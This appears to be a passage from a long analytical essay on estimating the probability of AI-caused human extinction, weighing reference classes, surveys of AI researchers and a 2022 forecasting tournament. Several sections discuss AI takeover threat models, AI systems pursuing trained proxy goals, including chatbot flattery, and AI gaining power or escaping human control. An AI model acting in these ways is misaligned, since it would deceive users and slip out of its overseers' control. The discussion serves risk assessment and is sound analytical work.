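He chose Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). Laplace's rule of succession uses Beta(1, 1), which gives 1/(*n* + 2). The table adds a third prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), for someone who initially thinks a frightening invention has a 1% chance of ending humanity. The last column gives the rate at which humanity would have had only a 1% chance of escaping *n* times in a row.

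| Threatening inventions so far | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Rule of succession | Beta(0.01, 0.99) | Rate that leaves a 1% chance of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% | none |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 0.09% | 37% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 5.6% |

Freitas-Groff counted roughly 10 inventions when he grouped them into distinct categories and 80 to 90 when he counted them one at a time. A third method gave about seven inventions: he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and assumed the same share for the past. No fact settles whether dynamite and the hydrogen bomb are two trials or one, and going from 10 inventions to 80 divides the answer by about seven. The prior matters even more, since with 10 inventions the answer in the first column is fifty times the answer in the third, based on the same evidence.

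Freitas-Groff regards the first column as closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it starts at 50% and ignores everything else known about human survival. The clean record does count against the extreme view that a typical frightening invention has an even chance of killing everyone, since the chance of surviving ten would then be about 1 in 1,000. But few people hold that view, and those most worried about AI think it differs in an important way from the other inventions on the list.

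The count also gives every safe outcome the same weight. Nuclear weapons count as one safe trial despite their close calls, the same as an invention that caused a brief scare and never hurt anyone. The data are better on the other question, whether a major invention transforms the world, because some have done so. Writing and the technologies of the Industrial Revolution count as successes, so the prior has less influence.

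### How often something kills a tenth of humanity

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to study disasters short of extinction. He found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population at the time. Seventeen of them (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics) killed at least 1% within a decade. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

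Among events that kill more than 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent. Events that kill 10% of humanity should therefore occur about once in 500 years, which is a chance of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over the next 25 years. This is the nearest thing to a base rate for an AI catastrophe, which is defined with the same 10% threshold but a time limit of five years instead of ten.

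The 0.2% depends heavily on the fitted pattern, since a rate of once in 500 years implies about one such event since 1500. The pattern also has to break down somewhere, because extending it to the death of everyone would give a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 5,000, nearly three times the highest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the age of the species. Conditions have also changed. Steinhardt's larger set includes nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. He attributes the drop in famines to better food supplies, which may last, and the drop in wars to American dominance, which may not.

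New technology did not directly cause any event on the short list, and Steinhardt accepts that this should lower estimates of the risk from AI. But he notes that the actual causes were either large from the start, like a change in climate, or able to grow, as pathogens and invasive animals do by multiplying and armies do by coordinating. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in bigger groups than people can. Few earlier technologies had those properties. Steinhardt therefore adds ten percentage points for AI to the 5% over 25 years calculated from historical records. The ten points reflect his own judgement of how much the resemblance matters, and someone who found it less striking could add one point without contradicting his data.

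### Humans and the other animals

Arguing from that resemblance is arguing by analogy. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the general form: B has a certain consequence, A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, so A has that consequence too. It is hard to decide which ways are relevant, and the best test is whether the mechanism that produced the outcome in one case is also present in the other. *Against Most AI Risk Analogies* argues that people who worry about AI apply such tests unevenly. They reject a comparison with Google Maps because programmers wrote its code deliberately, whereas nobody designs a trained model that way, but they scrutinize comparisons with chimpanzees much less.

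The most familiar of these comparisons is what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. The analogy supports the premise that a more capable AI system could prevail over humans. In the proposed mechanism, a newcomer with better methods spreads into an environment and uses the resources there without regard for the residents.

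There is good evidence that this happened. About half of all species of very large animals died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, while humans were spreading across the world. According to Freitas-Groff, the losses were 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. He takes this as a hint that AI would be more dangerous if it improved abruptly. Humans were not the only cause, however. According to a review that Steinhardt follows, people caused most of the losses in Australia and on islands, and climate change caused most of those in Eurasia.

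The chance of human extinction from AI implied by past arrivals of new species depends on which species one counts. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the figure is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven never caused an extinction, so the average across great apes is 6.25%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. Introduced mammals also suggest a low figure, since each new predator on an island raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

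I would put little weight on the division by 450.

Lemurs and marmosets are poor models for systems that can out-think people, which are the only systems the worry concerns. The division does illustrate a valid point, which Freitas-Groff takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence seems to bring dominance only past some level, or only when combined with something else, such as language and accumulated knowledge.

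The comparison also depends on the speed one chooses to assume. The large animals took thousands of years to disappear. If AI acts at the pace of a biological species, the figures based on humans fall to about zero for the first fifty years. If time is instead measured by the amount of computation, the full 50% applies, because Freitas-Groff estimates that fifty years of superhuman AI would involve as much thinking as humans had done by the time of the extinctions. He includes both cases.

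Biology also explains why extinctions are rare. Steinhardt describes how prey evolve defences as predators improve, and how a predator that eats too much of its prey starves. Predators usually wipe out a species only when they enter a place where the prey has no defences and they have other food. Humans met both conditions. An AI that needed people to run power stations and chip factories would harm itself by destroying them, more like a predator with a single prey. That protection would weaken as machines took over the work.

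The analogy is weakest on motive. *The Selfish Machine* points out that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and asks why an AI that did not evolve this way would want to dominate anyone. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a gene's spread depends on what its carrier does, whereas deceiving a user does not lead to more copies of a deployed language model. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) compares AI development to animal breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce. On this account, the danger depends on who controls the selection, and would be much greater if AI systems copied themselves and competed with nobody choosing among them.

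The breeding comparison is a reasonable objection to the idea that AI would desire power as animals do, but it doesn't answer the thesis of instrumental convergence, which requires no survival instinct. The record of extinctions is therefore evidence about what a more capable rival can do, but the argument that AI would be a rival needs other support.

### Evolution and the goals of trained systems

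*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, compares how AIs get their goals in training to how animals got theirs through natural selection. Selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, without making them want to. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, without knowing about winter. Humans like sugar because sweet foods used to be nutritious, but now that factories can make sweets, this liking damages their health.

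Developers train AI models by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model in whatever direction improves its score. Like natural selection, it selects for behaviour and cannot directly install an intention. A drive that happens to produce the desired behaviour during training will score just as well as the intended one, but may produce different behaviour once the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares think the flattery that some chatbots show their users is an early example.

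Some writers have also used evolution to argue that AI capability will suddenly leap ahead of the methods for keeping it safe, which they call the sharp left turn. Human abilities did leap after millions of years of slow change. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that leap to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation of 20 years. For most of history, nearly all of that learning died with the animal, and only the slow change in genes carried over. Then culture let people pass on what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than before.

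AI training has no such blockage to remove, since developers already put most of their computing power into one long run and keep the result. Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but he argues persuasively that the case for it must rest on how that process works, not on the history of apes.

Pope makes a similar objection about goals. He argues that each human brain learns from scratch in the world it is born into, so ancient and modern people are two separate training runs. The differences in their behaviour therefore don't show one trained system going wrong in a new setting, though people often describe humans as trained on the savannah and then moved to a world of supermarkets. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) adds that evolution could only adjust a genome, which then had to build a brain that would want the right things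 in any environment, while developers adjust the artificial brain directly. Evolution's failure at the harder task is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail at the easier one.

It is not even clear that evolution failed to align humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and finds that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. Others point to contraception and falling birth rates as evidence that humans have stopped pursuing what evolution trained them to do. A commenter on the 2026 essay observed that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and that calling this aligned or misaligned is a matter of interpretation.

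Pope holds that if people know why something happened in evolution, and know that AI lacks that cause, they should stop citing evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every reference class. Pope's rule is correct when its conditions hold, but people seldom understand both evolution and AI well enough to be sure that they do. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that the human case proves only that a process that selects for a result can produce a creature with other goals. A single case can't show how often this happens. The essay also argues that experiments on real AI systems are now better evidence than the analogy. Similarly, reports from the front are a better guide to the toll of a war in progress than the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people.

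### The bomb as a precedent

Nuclear technology is a precedent for taking a danger seriously before anything has gone wrong. *Can we know what to do about AI?* lists the physicist Leo Szilard among people who acted on predictions about the distant future. In the mid-1930s, about a decade before the first atomic explosion, he tried to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction out of German hands. He was right not to be reassured by the lack of past nuclear explosions.

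The analogy supports the premise that a technology can become vastly more powerful within a few years. Both cases involve a process that may feed itself. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows if on average more than one of them does so. AI systems that help to build better AI systems might have a similar threshold. Physicists could measure the number of neutrons and calculate what would happen, but AI researchers have no single quantity that would show in advance whether improvement will accelerate or fade. The same list includes the 1975 WASH-1400 study, which tried to assess the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. Its engineers could use failure records for pumps and valves, but no similar records exist for the parts of a mind.

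The larger difference is that a bomb has no goals, so the precedent has no bearing on whether machines would turn against people. Szilard is also a hand-picked example, and people forget most false alarms. A commenter on the list remarked that many of its cases are famous because the predictions were prescient or had great effects, so the proportion of successes among them means almost nothing.

### Who gets to pick the class

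With so many comparisons available, people can usually find one that supports what they already believe. In Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, three people choose different comparisons for self-improving AI. A LessWrong user called taw grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by taw's count, has ever been right. Robin Hanson grouped it with the great accelerations in growth. The human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. From this he projected a next stage in which the economy doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would expect a break with everything before it.

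Each choice of reference class looks reasonable, but the three predictions have nothing in common. Yudkowsky notes that whatever happens, it will be easy to say afterwards which class AI belonged to. He suspects that people often look for a class that fits their conclusion and then present it as the neutral starting point.

Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson was discouraging further argument. Hanson had written that people go on reasoning from particulars because it lets them show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky read this as implying that the reference class had settled the matter and only vanity could prolong the discussion. Hanson protested that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments and had never treated the growth figures as conclusive. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but stood by his criticism of that post. Another commenter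 thought it acceptable for Hanson to warn that he expected a certain kind of evidence to be poor, as long as he was willing to hear it.

Freitas-Groff answers the first complaint by recommending that people start from his classes and then update on specific arguments, according to how strongly each favours one side. He also thinks the classes can be used to test those arguments. If intelligence as such leads to the seizure of resources, it should have done so in animals too, and biologists can check. He responds to the charge that each side picks its own class by arguing that some classes are plainly more plausible than others and that the spread of results still indicates a reasonable range. He admits that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large".

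The spread is less informative than he suggests, because it reflects which comparisons he happened to think of. Adding ten more kinds of faulty product would lower the geometric mean without adding any information about AI. His better reply is that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a given number. An extinction prior near 50% requires relying on what humans did to large animals, without averaging in the other apes, while one below 0.1% requires treating AI like an asteroid or a bioterrorist attack. People who hold these two priors therefore disagree about whether AI will act as a capable rival with aims of its own, and they would have to study AI to settle that.

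## Surveys of AI researchers

Whether advanced AI would act as a rival with its own aims is partly a technical question, so the views of people who build AI systems are relevant. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has run four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median was again 5% in the second survey, although another team had got 2% from a similar question.

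### Who answered in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third and largest round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

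For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to avoid hearing only from people worried about AI. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to 1,003 people and no payment to another 1,003. The offer brought in more replies, so it paid every respondent $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

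The team then compared respondents with non-respondents. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, and researchers with a first degree from Asia at 84%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while researchers educated in Asia gave higher risks, so the two biases partly cancel. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, but those who did answered much like everyone else.

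Checks of this kind cannot detect people who did not reply because of their opinions. Of those who replied, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the share among the 85% who did not reply was 48%, the share among all the researchers would be 0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 48%, or 49.5%, and the true median would fall below 5%. The exact median is therefore sensitive to who replied, but the finding that many researchers see a real risk is much more robust. For fewer than a quarter of all the researchers to give 5% or more, the share among those who did not reply would have to be below about 19%, a third of the share among those who did.

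Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, addresses the concern about self-selection in the organization's *FAQ*. She accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group, which is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result. Grace also defends the response rate as normal, since surveys with more than 20,000 invitations usually get about 10%, though a normal rate can still leave a biased sample. Other critics suspect that the survey was designed to please its funders. She replies that funding for such work has been easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents, which reduces bias.

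### The questions about extinction

Respondents imagined a future with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. They gave the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave the worst category a probability of 5% or more.

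Each person also randomly received one of three narrower questions. All three began "What probability do you put on" and included the words "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
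| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points | 20 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more. None of the questions separates extinction from disempowerment. Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses and says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

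The second question is the closest to the threat from unfriendly AI. Its answers had a higher median and mean than those to the question about disasters caused by AI advances in general, even though that broader category includes disasters caused by people's inability to control AI and so must be at least as probable. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Psychologists have found in other subjects that people often judge a specific story more probable than a general description that includes it. The word "control" may have brought a particular story to mind.

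### Tasks, occupations and lightning

Wording had a far larger effect on the dates researchers gave. When Grace and colleagues combined the forecasts, high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Other respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. Since occupations consist of tasks, high-level machine intelligence, which would beat people at every task, should be able to do every job. The gap was even wider in 2022, when the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

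Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about actual jobs may have made people think of obstacles. Some people may also have considered physical work when answering about occupations but not about tasks. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

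A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add a third method. They asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extrapolated from that pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the answer about tasks and far from the answer about occupations.

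The answers about extinction look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% however the team asked. But the team always asked for a percentage, and an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that this affects the answers. They gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

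Critics of the AI Impacts survey infer that "5%" may just be how people express a tiny chance. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents wrote 10 or 50, which can hardly mean almost zero. She adds that researchers have seen the lightning effect only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are better. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up. It is less convincing if they had no number in mind and based their answer on whatever the question suggested, which the gap between the answers for tasks and occupations makes plausible.

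### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

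On the general question about AI advances, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. These shares fit the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% that the commentator Richard Hanania had reported for the same survey.

A small change in opinion doubled the median from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median moves to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, more than 41% already did. The mean across the three versions rose only from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

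The date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer, to 2042, and the date for all occupations moved to 2098, leaving a 56-year gap. Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers are also two years old, in a field that changes every few months.

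When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) described a newer survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted in two years, but supporting a slowdown is also different from feeling more optimistic about one.

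### Other people and other outcomes

Three newer surveys put questions about AI disasters, or about existential risk in general, to quite different groups.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | none | Median 10%, middle half from 1% to 25% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, middle half from 14% to 50% |
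| Panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | Extinction or a comparable loss of control, caused by AI | 2050 | From low to 60–80%, with some declining to estimate |

The summit attendees' median estimate was two and a half times that of the AI authors, even though the attendees' question had a deadline and the authors' question did not. Part of the difference is explained by the attendees' question covering every cause, including nuclear war and engineered plagues. Selection probably explains more of it, because people who attend a summit on existential risk usually already think the risk is serious. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but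 saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

The high numbers from the panel of 272 have little to do with unfriendly AI. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed the panel using the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings, here over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 24 risks included discrimination, loss of privacy and disinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the one for an AI catastrophe, and one very destructive hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Under such a definition, an expert can easily give a pessimistic answer while thinking that AI will never escape human control.

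The panel gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody adds more safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents this as a single 10% chance. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such harm would be above 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They overlap, since a cyberattack could also be a weapon, so the combined figure should be lower, though it could still be far above 10%. When the panel assumed cost-effective safeguards, every estimate fell, but five stayed above 10%.

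The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a question much more directly related to the threat from unfriendly AI. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group thought too little was known to give a number, a view that surveys reporting only medians mostly leave out.

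Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation. In the 2024 round, 83% of researchers thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI whose goals were set wrongly.

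### Tools or agents

None of these surveys explains why researchers disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates the reasons ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

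Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on the statement about turning AIs off, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

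The least concerned respondents also knew least about the arguments. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to the case for concern. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but people may instead know little about the arguments because they find the danger far-fetched and have little reason to read about it. The sample is also small, and it includes only about ten safety researchers (9%), most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge.

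The 2023 AI Impacts survey had the same problem with cause and effect. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking may have led them to the higher number, or worry may have led them to think. (The preprint also contains a much larger contrast, in which 71% of the thoughtful group and 34% of the other gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. The 71% cannot be right, because the same preprint gives the thoughtful group a median of 5% on that question.)

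Still, Field's clusters suggest that the disagreement is about whether AI systems will have goals of their own and whether people could stop them, which are two of the three claims behind the threat. In a related question, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that some AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. More than 80% thought it likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

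### What the answers are evidence of

The AI Impacts surveys are fairly reliable direct evidence of what AI researchers think. Grace argues that this is valuable in itself, because the surveys disprove the claim people used to make that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been reassuring if true. Some critics say that nobody should guess at the probability of such risks without a tested quantitative model. Grace would also prefer a good model, but she replies that governments already act on guesses about AI whenever they speed up or slow down its development, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

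By Bayes' rule, the surveys are evidence about the threat itself only to the extent that researchers would answer differently if the danger were smaller. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%, which helps Grace show that worried people did not inflate the result. But some of these respondents could not remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines. Their answers seem to reflect only a general sense that the danger cannot be ruled out, so they would probably have said 5% even if the danger were smaller.

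The number of respondents also gives a false impression of precision. With 1,321 answers, the standard error of the mean is only 0.6 percentage points, but that measures uncertainty about the average opinion, not about the risk. Researchers read the same papers, follow the same news and talk to one another, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then *n* respondents are worth only

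*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,321 researchers are worth about ten, and inviting a million more would not raise the figure above ten. Nobody knows the real correlation. The three mathematicians from one university are a reminder that it may be high within some groups, and the Delphi method raises it on purpose by having experts read one another's reasons.

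Hanania is harsher about the spread of answers. He writes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that these experts cannot agree on anything. Answers from 1% to 25% and beyond cannot all be close to the truth, and Grace and colleagues say much the same. They add that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes good, though this depends on the errors being different enough to cancel. The disagreement does count against confidence at either extreme. If there were a simple technical reason why AI could never threaten humanity, or why it was bound to, more of the people who build it would probably have found it.

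AI researchers know about AI, but they have no known special talent for forecasting, and studies of other fields have often found that experts forecast poorly. Their own record also gives some reason for doubt. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that the earlier forecasts had missed something important. Over the same fourteen months, their estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment barely changed, although an earlier arrival would leave less time to make the technology safe. Superforecasters, who do have a record of skilled forecasting, gave much lower probabilities than domain experts in a 2022 tournament.

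## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked superforecasters and domain experts to forecast the same dangers and then try to change one another's minds. When Covid-19 made such risks topical, Tetlock and Karger had looked for a systematic set of estimates and found mostly individual opinions, such as those in the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The tournament offered money for accuracy and for good arguments, whereas AI Impacts paid its respondents a flat fee.

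The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's later posts swap these two numbers. The full report on the tournament lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the number of superforecasters as 80, but reports AI forecasts from 88 of them.

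The experts were volunteers drawn from about 500 applicants. Karger calls them a convenience sample in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' estimates. But three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Absences like these would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

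### Four stages of argument

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at another team's forecasts and could revise its own again. Across all the stages, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning.

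Every participant made forecasts about the main disasters for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the people whose short-range forecasts turned out best.

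### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Bonuses of that kind do not work for extinction. A standard way to score a forecast is the Brier score, a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 3% expects a penalty of

0.03(1 − *p*)² + 0.97*p*²

which is smallest at *p* = 0.03, so the honest answer is also the best one. After an extinction, however, nobody would be around to impose the first part of the penalty. That leaves 0.97*p*², and the best answer becomes zero whatever the forecaster believes. Few people would work hard today for a prize payable in 2100 anyway.

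In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying people to predict what another group of good forecasters will say. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three agree on any number, nobody gains by switching. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the serious modelling, they can win only by answering 500 million, so they have to do the modelling too.

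In the mathematical version, each forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others' average, with weight π, which is the size of the prize. The best forecast is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Forecasters can give their honest estimate without hurting their chance of the prize if they think the others are as well informed and unbiased as they are, but not if they expect the others to be wrong. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 3% and expects the others to average 0.4%. An expert who cares equally about honesty and the prize should forecast 1.7%, and one who cares only about the prize should forecast 0.4%. The proposed remedy is to use forecasters with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. Such forecasters are hard to find for questions about extinction, on which each of the two groups thought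 the other was wrong.

Private knowledge is another difficulty, because using a fact that the other group has missed can only reduce a forecaster's chance of winning the prize. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. But on average only five of them would find it, and their team's median would hardly move unless those five convinced the rest. The method can also reward secret agreements between friends on different teams, and laziness if everybody expects everybody else to be lazy.

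Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about quantities such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group could win money for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups did equally well. Their median errors were about half a standard deviation below the lottery group's average error, compared with a third of a standard deviation for the lottery group's own median. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of uncertainty, paying for accuracy worked slightly better. The test shows that paying people to match superforecasters is a good substitute for paying for accuracy on questions where superforecasters are known to be accurate, but nobody knows whether they are accurate about 2100.

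Participants gave their own probability for each long-range question and separately predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and the experts. Only the predicted medians received a reciprocal score. The well-known extinction figures are participants' own probabilities, which Karger describes as unincentivised, although Hadshar lists incentives among the figures' advantages over surveys.

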